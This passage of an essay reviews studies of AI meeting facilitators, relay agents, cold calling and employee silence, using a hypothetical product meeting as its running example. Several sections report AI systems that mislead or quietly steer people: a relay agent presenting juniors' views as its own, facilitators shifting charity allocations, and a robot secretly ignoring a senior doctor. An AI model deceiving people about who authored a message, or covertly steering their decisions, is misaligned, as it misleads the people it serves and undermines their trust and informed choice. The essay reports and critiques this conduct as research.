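The researchers told all participants that the agent's messages came from the AI. This misled seniors about whose views the relayed messages contained, which was relevant to their decision. It is reasonable to give a colleague's considered objection more weight than a machine's routine question, but the seniors couldn't tell which they were reading. The deception also hurt the juniors it was meant to protect, because it led seniors to treat their views as a machine's. Several participants said they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Juniors who knew about the relay also rated the agent's fairness at 4.00, compared with 5.58 among juniors who saw only counterarguments.

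Keeping a source confidential doesn't require a lie. A human facilitator who had learned about the component in private could, with the engineer's permission, say, "Someone has raised a concern about the component." An assistant could do the same. The director would then know that one of the other four had doubts, which Lee and colleagues wanted to prevent, but at least she would know to take the concern seriously.

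An assistant could also announce at the start that some of its posts pass on private concerns and others are its own, and that it will never reveal which are which. This would keep much of the disguise without deceiving anyone. It would also give the director a reason to answer every post, since any of them might come from her team. The assistant would have to refuse every question about a post's source, because if it admitted to writing one post but declined to comment on another, the director could guess that the second came from a person. Lee and colleagues did not test this version. In the version they tested, the director could ask, "Does anyone here actually think that?" and the assistant would have to lie, dodge the question or expose the engineer's dissent.

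The relay could also help someone who already has influence. If everyone in the product meeting can use it, the director can privately write that customers are counting on Friday, and the assistant will present this as its own view. Lee and colleagues warn that members of a majority could exploit anonymity in this way. Restricting the relay to junior staff would prevent this, but it would make it much easier to guess who sent a message.

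Lee and colleagues suggest some improvements. The sender could see the reworded message, edit it and choose when to post it. A rule could also require the group to respond to each concern before voting, for example with one line from every member. In the product meeting, the director would have to answer the question about the component before she confirmed Friday. This rule would do more to address indifference than better rewording would, but a false claim of authorship would still be dishonest.

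### Can an AI give credit the way a colleague can?

Amplification draws attention to an idea's author instead of hiding them. In *'Amplification' of other people's ideas bolsters one's own status, KU research finds* (Niccum, 2021), the researchers trace their interest in it to a newspaper story about women on President Obama's staff. When one of them made an important point, others repeated it and named her, so the men could not ignore the idea or claim it as their own.

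Bain, Kreps and colleagues (2021) tested amplification in *Amplifying Voice in Organizations*, defining it as "public endorsement of another person's contribution, with attribution to that person." They ran two experiments and a field study in an organization, with more than 2,760 participants in the United States. Amplification raised the status of both speakers and amplifiers. Speakers gained as much when they warned about a problem as when they proposed an improvement. One study covered every combination of men and women as speaker and amplifier, and Niccum reports essentially no difference between the combinations.

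The Mendoza College of Business, where one of the researchers worked, reports that people rated the same ideas as better when someone had amplified them. The researchers, quoted by RealKM (2021), use this to explain why the speaker's status rises. Amplifiers also gained more status than they would have by staying quiet, promoting their own ideas or even suggesting new ones. These results concern how people judge a speaker and an idea, so a team could think better of the junior engineer and still release the product on Friday.

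A group assistant could easily imitate amplification, but perhaps without the same effect. When the designer spends part of a short meeting supporting the engineer's point, he gives up time he could have used for his own. The others can infer that he thinks the point matters, and they may already trust his judgment. An assistant gives up nothing when it praises a point, and if it praised everyone, the others would learn nothing from its praise. If it praised only the best ideas, it would be judging the content of the discussion, which a neutral facilitator is supposed to avoid. Senior members who ignore an AI's objection may also ignore its praise.

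According to Niccum, amplification can also mean clarifying an idea or asking the group to consider it, so it doesn't have to include praise. An assistant might post, "The junior engineer said the component failed the cold test. Nobody has responded to that yet." The others can check both statements against the conversation, so they don't need to respect the assistant's judgment. The post also directs them to the engineer, whom they can question. This looks like the most promising way for an AI to give credit, but it still needs a test because the studies by Bain and colleagues involved people endorsing other people.

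Even if the assistant's support worked, some of the benefit would disappear, because a colleague who amplifies someone gains status, which is useless to an assistant. If the assistant always spoke first, the designer would lose a chance to gain status, and the engineer would learn less about who supported him. The assistant might do better to wait and post only if no colleague had taken up the point.

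Amplification also cannot help someone who never speaks. The engineer has to risk speaking up on his own first, and the assistant's post then draws more attention to him. He might be grateful, or he might have hoped the director would forget what he said. A sensible assistant would let members turn off amplification for their own comments.

### What the virtual-teammate experiment found

An AI might also encourage people without relaying or endorsing what they say. RealKM's *When AI appears female, it helps women speak up at work* describes an experiment in which a virtual teammate with a female voice made outnumbered women more willing to speak than before. The original paper, *The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024), supports a narrower claim.

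Hwang and Won recruited 178 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the teammate was a voice with an abstract shape on the screen. RealKM instead describes the participants as nearly 200 employees and the teammate as an avatar. The participants met on Zoom in 60 teams of three, with either one woman and two men or one man and two women. Each team spent 10 minutes thinking of ways to save water or energy and 15 minutes deciding which employees to promote. The teammate had a female voice in one task and a male voice in the other, in random order. After every three turns by the participants, an experimenter played a recorded contribution from a script that ChatGPT had written. All the participants believed they were working with a real AI.

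The only woman on a team talked more and offered more ideas when the voice was female. The only man on a team talked more when the voice was male, but he concentrated less on the task. The voice had less effect on people who had been severely marginalized in the past, although they might seem to need support most.

The experiment shows that women did more when the agent had a female voice than when it had a male one. Every team had a voice agent in both tasks, so the experiment can't show whether women did more than they would have without one. The female voice may have encouraged them, the male voice may have discouraged them, or both. The agent contributed from the same kind of script whichever voice it used, so it wasn't defending the women's ideas.

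Hwang and Won chose this light touch partly because earlier researchers had worried that openly helping a minority member could put that person on the spot. Their results fit the remark by the junior who felt less alone when an AI also disagreed with the seniors. But the experiment varied gender, and none of the participants had authority over the others. One of the people listening to the junior engineer can affect his career, and a change of voice would not alter that.

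## Do hosts and dominant speakers make room when an AI asks them to?

An assistant could ask the director to talk less instead of voicing the engineer's objection. It can do this openly, but the request works only if she listens. If a colleague told her she was crowding people out, she might worry about what that colleague would think if she carried on. She has no such reason to care about an assistant, and she can also switch it off.

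*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people in video meetings respond to requests like this. Its "virtual co-host" was a fairly simple program that followed fixed rules and sent private text messages.

### Asking the quiet person first

The procedure came from nine people whom the researchers asked to design a co-host for their own workplace meetings. All nine wanted some control over what it did. One sketched a cycle in which the software notices a possible problem and checks with the people affected before acting.

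In the resulting program, the co-host first recorded how long each person spoke. It then privately asked everyone with below-average speaking time whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether the behavior of anyone other than the host had inhibited them, and whether they had any anonymous feedback for the host. It asked these questions after eight minutes if anyone except the host had spoken for more than twice or less than half the average time, and otherwise halfway through the meeting. If nobody answered, it did nothing more.

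If someone had not felt able to express themselves, the co-host sent the host advice and a bar chart of speaking times. If someone had felt inhibited by another member, it also told the most talkative member to let others contribute more. The co-host then sent both recipients a new chart every four minutes until they told it to stop.

In the product meeting, the analyst could answer that nothing was wrong, while the junior engineer could say he hadn't felt able to speak. Speaking time alone doesn't show this difference, so asking them is an improvement.

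However, the procedure is less suited to a host who dominates. The question about being inhibited excluded the host, and the chart left out the host's own speaking time, because the researchers didn't want to discourage hosts from leading. So the director would see the senior engineer's eight minutes as the longest bar, and her own 15 minutes would not appear.

Participants generally liked being asked. All but one of the quieter people the researchers interviewed preferred it to software that acted by itself. They preferred it even to imagined software that could read their feelings perfectly, because they wanted to decide whether the software acted for them. But of the 17 people who received questions, only seven answered all three, while 11 answered the first two and 14 answered at least one. Just one person wrote any feedback for the host.

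### Better ratings without better behavior

Houtti and colleagues tested the co-host in a study of 68 people in 12 groups, recruited through US universities and colleges. Each group had up to 30 minutes to rank 15 items by their usefulness to people adrift in a lifeboat, and the researchers chose its host at random. Seven of the groups, with 40 people in total, had the co-host. Afterwards, everyone rated the meeting.

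| Average rating | Better if | No co-host | Co-host | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Lower | 8.45 | 6.18 | 0.005 |
| Status effects | Lower | 7.83 | 6.05 | 0.04 |
| Discussion quality | Higher | 17.24 | 17.10 | 0.81 |
| Teamwork | Higher | 12.38 | 12.90 | 0.25 |

People in groups with the co-host reported fewer problems with communication and status. The result for status would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four ratings at once. The tests also treat the 68 people as independent, although members of a group were all rating the same meeting. The assignment of groups was not fully random either. For example, after three groups in a row were assigned to the condition without a co-host, the researchers placed the next two in the co-host condition by hand.

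The co-host hardly ever contacted a host or dominant speaker. In the first five groups that had it, participants' answers triggered its critical messages only twice, once because of a typing mistake. The researchers then added two groups in which they triggered the messages themselves, whatever the quieter members had answered. The co-host groups' ratings were still better when the researchers counted only those in which nobody had received such a message, so the messages can't explain the improvement.

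Houtti and colleagues suspect a placebo effect, in which people rate a meeting more highly because an AI is there to improve it. They worry that this could make firms complacent, since a manager who sees better survey results may stop looking for people who don't get a chance to speak.

A much larger experiment gives some support to that worry. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations between charities. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

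Groups can make better decisions without talking more equally. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three that had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked. An AI summarized the discussion, nudged quiet members and challenged early agreement. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent, but members' word counts were about as unequal as without the AI.

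*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse. In 281 groups, an AI facilitator raised the engagement of the least active members, but groups didn't make significantly better decisions with either an AI or a human facilitator. None of these three experiments gave some participants rank over others, so they can't show how a director would respond.

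### How hosts explained the messages away

The 2025 study included interviews with only a few people. Two of the three dominant speakers interviewed had missed every message. All four hosts who received messages had at least looked at them but felt little need to act.

The co-host sent one host a message saying that some people weren't comfortable expressing themselves. In the interview, the host responded that getting everyone to speak had always been a priority. When the message was sent, the quietest person in the meeting had spoken for ten seconds in more than eight minutes. This person later told the researchers, "I did not need to add my voice." So the host may have been right that nothing was wrong, but it isn't clear how the host could have known.

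Another host did 68.7 percent of the talking and finished in about 13 minutes, less than half the median time. This host saw no problem either, and argued that a quiet member with something to say would have said it. The director would be wrong to say the same about the junior engineer.

An innocent explanation for some of this is that the hosts may have sensed that the criticism didn't fit, since the researchers had triggered several messages without evidence of a problem. Houtti and colleagues respond with a single useful counterexample, in which a dominant speaker received a message while another member of the group really was frustrated. The speaker still felt they were being fair and asking for input, while the other member thought the group was rushing and leaving little time for discussion.

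The researchers' explanation is that an AI exerts little social pressure. They cite an experiment in which adults' answers shifted towards those of other people but not towards those of humanoid robots. They also cite a study of face-to-face meetings in which talkative members spoke less after everyone could see a display of speaking times. If the director sees a private chart, she learns that she talks a lot, which she may dispute or not mind. If the chart is public, she also knows that the other four can see how much she talks.

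Participants still wanted the charts to stay private. Even the frustrated member feared a shared display would make people uneasy. Privacy made the co-host acceptable to participants, but probably also made it easy to ignore.

Public messages may not work better in general. Córdova and colleagues compared private and group-wide messages and found the same accuracy with both, although people rated the group-wide version more highly. They also cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones. However, their AI mostly sent summaries and prompts, and people may welcome a public summary but resent public criticism.

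Houtti and colleagues propose several ways to add pressure. The assistant could warn people that a private message will become public if they ignore it, keep their microphones muted until they acknowledge the problem, or explain that it is acting for another member. All three rely on something other than the AI's own standing. The director would have to accept the first two when configuring the assistant, and someone who would agree to being muted probably needs it less than most. The third makes the request harder to dismiss, but it could also expose whoever had complained.

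### The host's mandate and the boss's chart

Participants granted the host authority. They were comfortable with the host seeing everyone's exact speaking time, even though the researchers had drawn the host's name at random. One said the host had "a mandate to make sure everyone has the room to speak." A host said that giving the chart of speaking times to the host made it a tool for looking after people, while showing it to everyone would make it a way to monitor their performance.

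These hosts had no power over anyone once the session ended, but one participant warned that "if you have a boss who doesn't like you ..." The chart put the people who had spoken least at the top and printed their names largest, so that a well-meaning host would notice them. But the director could read it as a list of people who don't contribute, and bring it up in the analyst's performance review.

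An assistant could avoid this by giving her advice that names no one, such as suggesting that she ask everyone for one concern before the group decides. She would then be unable to help a particular person, but she could still make room for the engineer.

### Holding people to their own standards

In their 2026 study, Houtti and colleagues tried to get around the AI's lack of authority by having people criticize themselves. They used induced hypocrisy, a psychological technique in which a person first agrees with a standard and then recalls a time they fell short of it. The gap is uncomfortable, and people can reduce the discomfort by changing what they do.

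The agent, a chatbot named Emily, privately asked each person for feedback after one meeting. It passed on only what that person approved, without their name. Before the next meeting, it showed people the feedback they had received and added its own suggestion about making sure everyone could participate. It helped each person set a goal and asked when they had last failed to meet it. The goal stayed on that person's screen during the meeting, visible only to them.

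For example, the director might agree that she wants to hear about risks before a release, then remember that she announced the last release date before anyone had mentioned a risk. If she sets a goal of asking for risks first, the reminder on her screen repeats her own commitment, so she can less easily dismiss it as a machine's opinion. She could still choose an easier goal.

The lab test involved 28 people in seven groups whose members already knew one another. Each group held one meeting after a short notice from the agent and another after the full conversation. Participants rated the second meeting significantly better on four of five measures. They also reported that the agent had influenced them much more, but this partly reflects the design of the comparison, since the notice before the first meeting did little except announce that the agent would ask for feedback later.

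Speaking time also became more balanced, according to the paper's abstract, but the evidence is weak. The change in the Gini coefficient had a p-value of 0.11. The average distance from an equal share, on the logarithmic scale described earlier, fell by 0.146, with a p-value of 0.15. If the director's distance fell by that amount, and the logarithms are natural, her speaking time would drop from 15 minutes to about 13. Neither change is statistically significant, but with seven groups the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

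The meeting with the full conversation always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers reduced this problem but couldn't remove it by recruiting people who knew one another and using two very different tasks. The new agent also differed from the 2025 co-host in several ways at once: it used a language model, spoke to people before the meeting instead of interrupting them, and gave them feedback from people they knew. A plain reminder before the meeting might have done as much as the hypocrisy procedure, but the experiment had no group that received one.

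### Why the consulting firm was different

The researchers then took the agent to a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. Ten people used it in their ordinary meetings, most of which had only two people, typically a project's supervisor and someone working under them.

| | Lab | Consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave feedback | 20 of 28 | 4 of 10 |
| Agent's reported influence after a notice (median, 0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.50 |
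| Agent's reported influence after the conversation | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| p-value for the change in influence | Below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Meeting ratings that improved significantly | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Three of the four employees who gave feedback offered only praise, and one made a substantive criticism. With only ten people, the lack of significant results proves little, but the interviews suggest several reasons why the agent was less useful there.

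The consultants at the firm often had another meeting or a client waiting, while people in the lab had time set aside for the agent. Questions about inclusion also seemed out of place in a short daily check-in about who would do what. The firm already had a process in which someone from human resources passed feedback between colleagues, so it wasn't obvious why anyone needed a chatbot for that.

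Anonymity also gave almost no protection in meetings of two, since any comment had to come from the other person. An employee who realized this would have good reason to send only praise or nothing. The lab groups had three to five people, which made comments a little harder to trace, and their members had signed up together as friends or colleagues.

The agent had some success when it did not carry messages. One employee tried to rush through the conversation by typing that the goal was to "get things done", and the agent steered it back to balanced participation. The employee adopted that goal and reported being more mindful of it in the meeting. A supervisor also tried to rush, and the agent pressed for a fuller answer. The supervisor then realized they had expected too much of a less experienced consultant, and decided to go back to basics and explain the context. Both accounts are self-reports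 from a single week, but the supervisor's comes closest to showing a senior person making room at an AI's prompting.

The same supervisor objected to AI-delivered feedback, arguing that employees need to learn to give difficult feedback directly because they will have to do it with clients. Another worried that people would word their criticism less carefully if they took no personal risk. Others wanted to ask follow-up questions or judge whether the critic knew the subject. These objections are sensible, especially at a firm that several employees described as open to feedback. But direct criticism is easier to recommend when the people you criticize don't decide on your promotion. Junior employees saw more value in avoiding a confrontation.

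This makes it harder to get firms to adopt such a tool, because the people with the most to gain usually don't choose the software. Houtti and colleagues contrast this pattern with a well-known study of the office program Lotus Notes, in which leaders were enthusiastic and employees held back. They suggest the agent could instead coach people to give feedback themselves, for instance by helping a junior employee word a criticism for a manager. Senior staff might accept that more readily, but the junior employee would again have to take the risk of criticizing the manager.

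### Influencing a senior person without asking

Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, tested a way to reduce a senior person's dominance that doesn't rely on that person accepting criticism. They recruited 30 people in Japan for ten groups, each with one experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. A 28-centimeter robot sat on the table during three ten-minute discussions. In one it stayed still. In another it turned towards whoever was speaking, and once a minute it turned to the quietest person and asked, "What do you think?" In the third it did this only for the two juniors and ignored the senior doctor.

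The robot's behavior had a significant overall effect on how long the senior doctors spoke (p = 0.026), and they tended to speak least when it ignored them. But no pairwise comparison was significant after correction. The closest was between ignoring the senior and attending to everyone (p = 0.053). The number of turns didn't change significantly for anyone, so Komura and colleagues infer that the seniors took shorter turns, and suggest that a speaker who gets no response may feel unrecognized and stop sooner.

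The senior doctors' satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three discussions, although ten doctors are too few to rule out a modest drop. They also weren't told how the robot would move, so they may not have realized that it was set to ignore them. A director who discovered this setting in her own AI assistant might be less satisfied.

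## Does calling on quiet members help them?

The robot's questions to the quietest doctor were a form of cold calling, the teachers' term for calling on someone who has not volunteered. Researchers have studied cold calling on a much larger scale in classrooms, along with gentler ways to bring quiet people into a discussion.

### From an open invitation to a cold call

| Method | What an assistant might do in the product meeting | How the junior engineer can stay silent |
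|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Ask whether anyone has concerns about Friday | Do nothing |
| Question announced in advance | Send the question the day before, then ask for answers | Do nothing, but without the excuse of surprise |
| Round with a right to pass | Ask all five people in turn for one concern | Say "pass" |
| Random calling | Draw a name and ask that person | Hope for another name, or decline aloud |
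| Cold calling by choice | Pick the junior engineer and ask him | Decline in front of everyone |

Methods lower in the table generally put more pressure on people. The order is approximate, because an assistant could announce a question in advance and still cold call people for the answer.

An open invitation to speak is easy to ignore, and silence in response is hard to interpret. WIA Report's *Study Examines Gender Gap in Q&A Participation After Lectures at Academic Conferences* (2022) describes research in which women and men were equally likely to hold back questions, but women more often did so because of anxiety and men more often to leave time for others. If nobody answers when the assistant asks about Friday, the assistant can't tell that the junior engineer has an objection and the analyst doesn't.

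The manner of the person asking may also matter. Kellogg Insight's *Want More Voices to Be Heard?* reports that women in the business-school classes studied took part less often than men on average, but roughly as often where professors were warmer, more approachable and more responsive. These professors may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, so their warmth may not fully explain the more even participation.

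Announcing a question in advance gives people time to prepare. The Teaching Professor's *Unpacking a Cold-Calling Technique* describes a course website that lists 10 to 12 factual questions the day before class. Students can find the answers in their notes or readings. The junior engineer could use the day to collect his test results and ask the senior engineer whether they look serious. The analyst could use it to check that there is nothing to add.

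In a round, everyone gets the same question, so nobody has to push into the conversation. The right to pass protects the analyst only if passing is ordinary, because when four people answer and one passes, the others notice. It helps if people who pass can come back in later, and if the director sometimes passes too.

Random calling makes more sense in a class of 40, where a full round would take too long, than in a meeting of five. If the assistant draws one of the five names for each question, it has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of calling on the junior engineer at least once in three questions, while a full round would always reach him. The main advantage of a random draw is that he knows nobody singled him out. If the assistant chooses him, he may wonder what it knows. If it has heard his objection in private and then asks him about the component in front of the director, it comes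 close to betraying him.

### The nominal group technique

In 1971, the management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published a procedure that combined several of these ideas. They called it the nominal group technique because members work alone for part of the session and are then a group in name only. It has four main steps.

First, the leader reads out a question, such as "What could go wrong if we release on Friday?", and everyone writes down answers in silence for several minutes. The junior engineer can write about the component before he hears the director say that the date is settled, so he has no senior opinion to defer to.

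Each person then reads out one idea in turn, and the leader writes it where everyone can see it, without discussion. The rounds continue until nobody has more to add, and anyone can pass. This step counters groups' tendency to give high-status members more chances to contribute. If the director has six ideas, she has to wait for the other four people before she reads out her second.

The group next goes through the list to make sure that everyone understands each item, not to argue for or against it. In an ordinary meeting, the others can dismiss the engineer's point by changing the subject, but here it has its own place on the list. The list also omits names, which makes it a little easier to judge ideas apart from their authors, but only a little, because everyone has just heard who read out each one.

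Finally, each person privately ranks the items they consider most important, and the leader adds up the results. Private ranking counters the pressure to give way in public. For example, each member of the product team might give three points to the most serious risk, two to the next and one to the third.

| Risk | Director | Senior engineer | Designer | Junior engineer | Analyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
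| Faulty component | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Untrained support staff | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Rival launch on the same day | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Unfinished manual | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The component comes first, although the director left it out of her three. The analyst may have passed in every round, but without the analyst's ranking the component would have come second, by 7 points to 8. So a quiet person can help a group decide without speaking. The ranking doesn't settle whether to release, and the director can still go ahead on Friday after reading it.

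The second step is the weak point for the junior engineer, because he has to read out his concern in front of her. If he is afraid to do that, he may not write it down. An assistant could collect the written ideas and show them all at once without names, but the engineer would then face the problems of anonymous comments, including the chance that she guesses who ran the test.

In a 1974 experiment, Van de Ven and Delbecq found that groups using the technique produced more ideas than groups in ordinary discussion. Having more ideas is useful when a group is listing risks, but a longer list doesn't show that a boss took the junior members' items seriously.

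### Juniors first

Another way to keep senior opinions from shaping junior ones is to hear the juniors first. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, contains an early example. In Danby's translation, *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), judges give their opinions starting with the eldest in non-capital cases, but with "those sitting at the side" in capital cases. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin* adds that these were the younger judges, and that the rule was meant to stop the eldest from unduly influencing the youngest.

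The Mishnah's rule that junior judges speak first was one of several precautions against a wrongful execution. In Danby's translation, three judges tried a non-capital case and 23 tried a capital one. A majority of one could acquit in a capital case, but a conviction needed a majority of two and had to wait until the following day. The rabbis therefore reserved the juniors-first order for decisions that nobody could reverse. A team could likewise use it when deciding on a product that is expensive to recall, but not on a web page that is easy to correct. The Mishnah is a legal text, so it can't show whether younger judges spoke more freely under the rule.

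In the product meeting, the speaking order wouldn't hide the director's preference, because she called the meeting to confirm a date and everyone can guess what she wants. Going first also exposes the junior engineer, because he has to object before he knows whether the designer shares his doubts. Speaking first gets his objection into the discussion, but he may drop it after the director replies, just as some of the Air Force sergeants dropped their first answer when a captain disagreed. Someone else may then have to raise it again.

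### What happens in classes with more cold calling

The best-known evidence for cold calling comes from Dallimore, Hertenstein and Platt's *Impact of Cold-Calling on Student Voluntary Participation* (2012). According to Learning and the Brain's *Cold Calling and Bad Pizza*, they followed more than 600 students in 16 sections of a college accounting course. In sections with frequent cold calling, voluntary participation rose from 68 to 86 percent over the term, and students became more comfortable in discussions. Neither measure changed in the other sections.

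The same researchers looked at men and women separately in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). Sumeracki explains in *Cold Calling and Classroom Discussions* that seven instructors taught the 16 sections from the same textbook, each in their own style. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose recorded who spoke in two class sessions. Where instructors rarely cold called, men volunteered more than women. Where instructors cold called often, both men and women volunteered more, and the increase was larger for women. Women in those sections also answered about as many questions as men.

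The two papers probably don't independently confirm each other, because each describes 16 sections of an accounting course and they may well be the same classes. The earlier paper reports that students' comfort increased with frequent cold calling, while Sumeracki reports no change in either kind of class in the later one. Neither result suggests that the average student became less comfortable.

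Both studies compared existing classes rather than randomly assigning instructors to cold call, so the instructors who did it often may have been better at running discussions in general. Sumeracki points out that students may also have chosen instructors whose style they liked. Another possibility is that students may volunteer for a question they can answer to avoid being called on later for one they can't, which would raise voluntary participation without making anyone more confident.

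A study of existing biology courses has similar limits. *Evidence-based teaching practices correlate with increased exam performance in biology* found that random calling was associated with better exam results once the researchers accounted for how demanding the exams were. However, it was associated with worse results where exams tested mostly simpler skills.

Levy and Bookin (2014), in *Cold calling and web postings*, ran two randomized experiments in a Harvard statistics course that one of them taught. In one section, they assigned students either to answer questions online before class and go on a list for cold calling, or to do neither. The first group spent about an hour more on reading before class but did no better on the midterm exam. In the other section, half the students had the online questions and half had the cold calling, and neither method worked better.

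The experiments never compared cold calling alone with no cold calling. They also tested a very mild version, in which the instructor drew one name per class from a list of about 40. Over the eight classes, a student on the list had less than a one-in-five chance of being called on. The main outcomes were reading and test scores, so these experiments can't show that cold calling makes quiet people volunteer later.

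### The students who go quiet

Cooper, Downing and Brownell (2018) report much more negative reactions in *The influence of active learning practices on student anxiety*. They interviewed 52 students at one US university about what raised or lowered their anxiety in large science classes. The interviewers didn't ask about cold calling, but 32 students brought up cold or random calling unprompted. Of these, 31 said it made them more anxious and one said it had no effect.

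The main cause was fear of negative evaluation, which is the fear that others will judge you badly. Students described watching for signs that the instructor might pick them, which left them less able to think about the question. "My brain stops," one said. Some knew the answer but couldn't put it into words, and one became much quieter in class after a bad experience.

These interviews can't show how common such reactions are. The researchers invited 1,086 students and interviewed the 52 who came, with no comparison group. Students who didn't mind cold calling had little reason to mention it when asked what affected their anxiety. But the interviews don't necessarily contradict the accounting study. Even if cold calling raised voluntary participation to 86 percent, the remaining 14 percent could include people who found it unbearable. The accounting sections also averaged about 40 students,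 while some of the interviewed students worried about speaking in front of hundreds.

Two larger surveys of biology students help separate the fear of an unexpected question from the fear of speaking. They are *Student anxiety in introductory biology classrooms* (England, Brigati and Schussler, 2017) and *How do undergraduates cope with anxiety resulting from active learning practices* (2020). Clickers are handheld devices that let students answer a multiple-choice question without speaking.

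| Average anxiety | 2017 survey (1 to 5) | 2020 survey (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold calling | 3.68 | 4.82 |
| Volunteering an answer | 3.47 | 4.04 |
| Group work | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| Clicker questions | 2.73 | 2.67 |

Cold calling ranked worst for anxiety both times, but volunteering was close, especially in 2017. Much of the anxiety seems to come from speaking in front of a whole class, whether students volunteer or are called on. This favors methods in which people write or talk in a small group first.

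Cooper and colleagues suggest that instructors walk around during group work, collect ideas and present them to the class, instead of relying on volunteers, which leaves some groups of students unheard. This resembles the AI relay in the Korean experiment, which seemed to leave juniors feeling worse. A teacher's relay may work better, because students know that the ideas came from their classmates and have reason to listen to the teacher.

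In *Cold Calling* (2025), Northern Ireland's Department of Education supports the practice but advises that it works best when students feel safe, have time to think, and know that a mistake will bring encouragement, not embarrassment. A teacher can do a lot to meet those conditions. An AI assistant in the product meeting can give people time to think, but it has little control over the other two.

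### Why a meeting is not a classroom

A teacher has a duty to develop students, and some of them need practice at speaking even if they would rather avoid it. The product meeting is held to decide about a release, not to teach the analyst to speak up. Whether anyone should press the analyst for their own good is a separate question.

Students and junior engineers also fear different things. A student mostly worries about being wrong. The Harvard instructor asked questions with known answers, such as the two conditions for omitted variable bias, and would have been pleased to hear them. The junior engineer may be right about the component and still annoy the person who writes his performance review, so encouragement after mistakes won't reassure him.

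Students also get many chances to speak over a term, most of which are soon forgotten. If they become more comfortable, it is probably because they have spoken many times without harm. The engineer may have only one chance to raise the component, and a cold reply from the director could discourage him for years. Speaking can harm someone socially even when the listeners are only classmates. In a survey of law students in *Gender Differences in Law School Classroom Participation*, women reported more backlash than men did for speaking in class, and this affected their willingness to take part.

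Calling on a quiet member can leave him worse off than staying silent would. Suppose the AI assistant asks whether he has any concerns about a component, and he panics and says no. The director can now truthfully report that he had a chance to object and didn't. If he raises a concern next week, he has to explain why he said the opposite. The Teaching Professor makes the related point that declining to answer also has consequences for students who have nothing to say when a teacher calls on them.

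But a direct question can also protect a quiet member. He may look like a troublemaker if he volunteers an objection, but when all five people have to name the most likely cause of a recall, finding faults is everyone's task. The wording matters because "no" isn't a natural answer to that question. This protection comes from asking everyone, so going around the group provides more of it than calling on him alone.

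Alsobay and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues both tested AI facilitators in groups without ranks, so their experiments don't show how well an assistant's invitation to speak would work in front of a boss. The facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' experiment nudged quiet members, but it also gave summaries and challenged early agreement, so the nudges may have contributed little to the better decisions.

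In a private message, it is probably easier to refuse an assistant than a manager, since people feel little need to please software. But when an assistant asks the junior engineer a question aloud, four people, including the director, turn to him and wait, so the assistant's lack of authority doesn't make it much easier for him to refuse.

The gentler methods would work well together in the product meeting. The assistant could send everyone the question about recalls the day before and give them three minutes to write at the start. It could then go round the table, with the director last, and let anyone pass and speak later. At a minute each, the round would take five of the 30 minutes. The analyst could pass without much embarrassment, and the junior engineer would have his test results in front of him when his turn came. The assistant could also ask the engineer privately beforehand whether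 he wants a turn at all. If he passes anyway, it should move on, because asking him again would amount to a cold call.

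## When is it paternalistic to draw out someone who prefers silence?

An assistant that moves on when a junior engineer declines to speak treats his silence as his own choice. This is easier to defend if he is leaving room for others than if he thinks he would lose a promotion by objecting. Whether the assistant should do more depends on why he is quiet and whom it would be acting for.

### Four reasons for saying nothing

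*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) sorts silence at work by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from having given up on being heard, defensive silence from fear of the consequences of speaking, and prosocial silence from wanting to benefit others, as when someone keeps a colleague's confidence. All three involve holding something back, so none describes the analyst, who has nothing to add.

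| Why a member is quiet | What might help | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks nobody will listen | Evidence that an objection could still move the date | A promise of anonymity |
| Fears the director's reaction | Protection, or a question that everyone has to answer | A public question to that person alone |
| Wants to protect a colleague who made a mistake | A question about the fault and not about who caused it | Asking for names |
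| Has nothing to add | Nothing | Another prompt |

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work* supports using different remedies. Its meta-analysis found that speaking up and withholding are only weakly related, with an average correlation of −0.15, so someone who talks a lot may still be holding a lot back. Psychological safety was more closely tied to withholding than to speaking up, and the reverse was true of people's belief that they could make a difference. Making the meeting safer may therefore do little for someone who has given up on making a difference.

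Kirrane, O'Shea and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the role of discrete emotions in silence versus speaking up*, asked employees on management courses at an Irish university to recall a recent time they had chosen to stay silent at work. The 108 people with usable answers gave 328 reasons that fitted one of the three motives. Of these, 42 percent were acquiescent, 32.4 percent prosocial and 25.6 percent defensive. The categories are loose (the researchers counted "taking time to think" as prosocial), and the question left out most people who had nothing to say. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a quiet person is afraid.

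*Do I Hear the Whistle…?* adds opportunistic silence, in which people withhold information for their own advantage. This kind deserves less sympathy. If the senior engineer also knew about the faulty component but wanted a bonus for releasing on time, the team would have every right to ask about it.

### Untested beliefs about the boss

Defensive silence often rests on general rules about bosses. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined these rules in four studies, defining them as unquestioned beliefs about when and why it is dangerous or improper to speak up at work. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that these beliefs kept people from making even suggestions meant to help the company.

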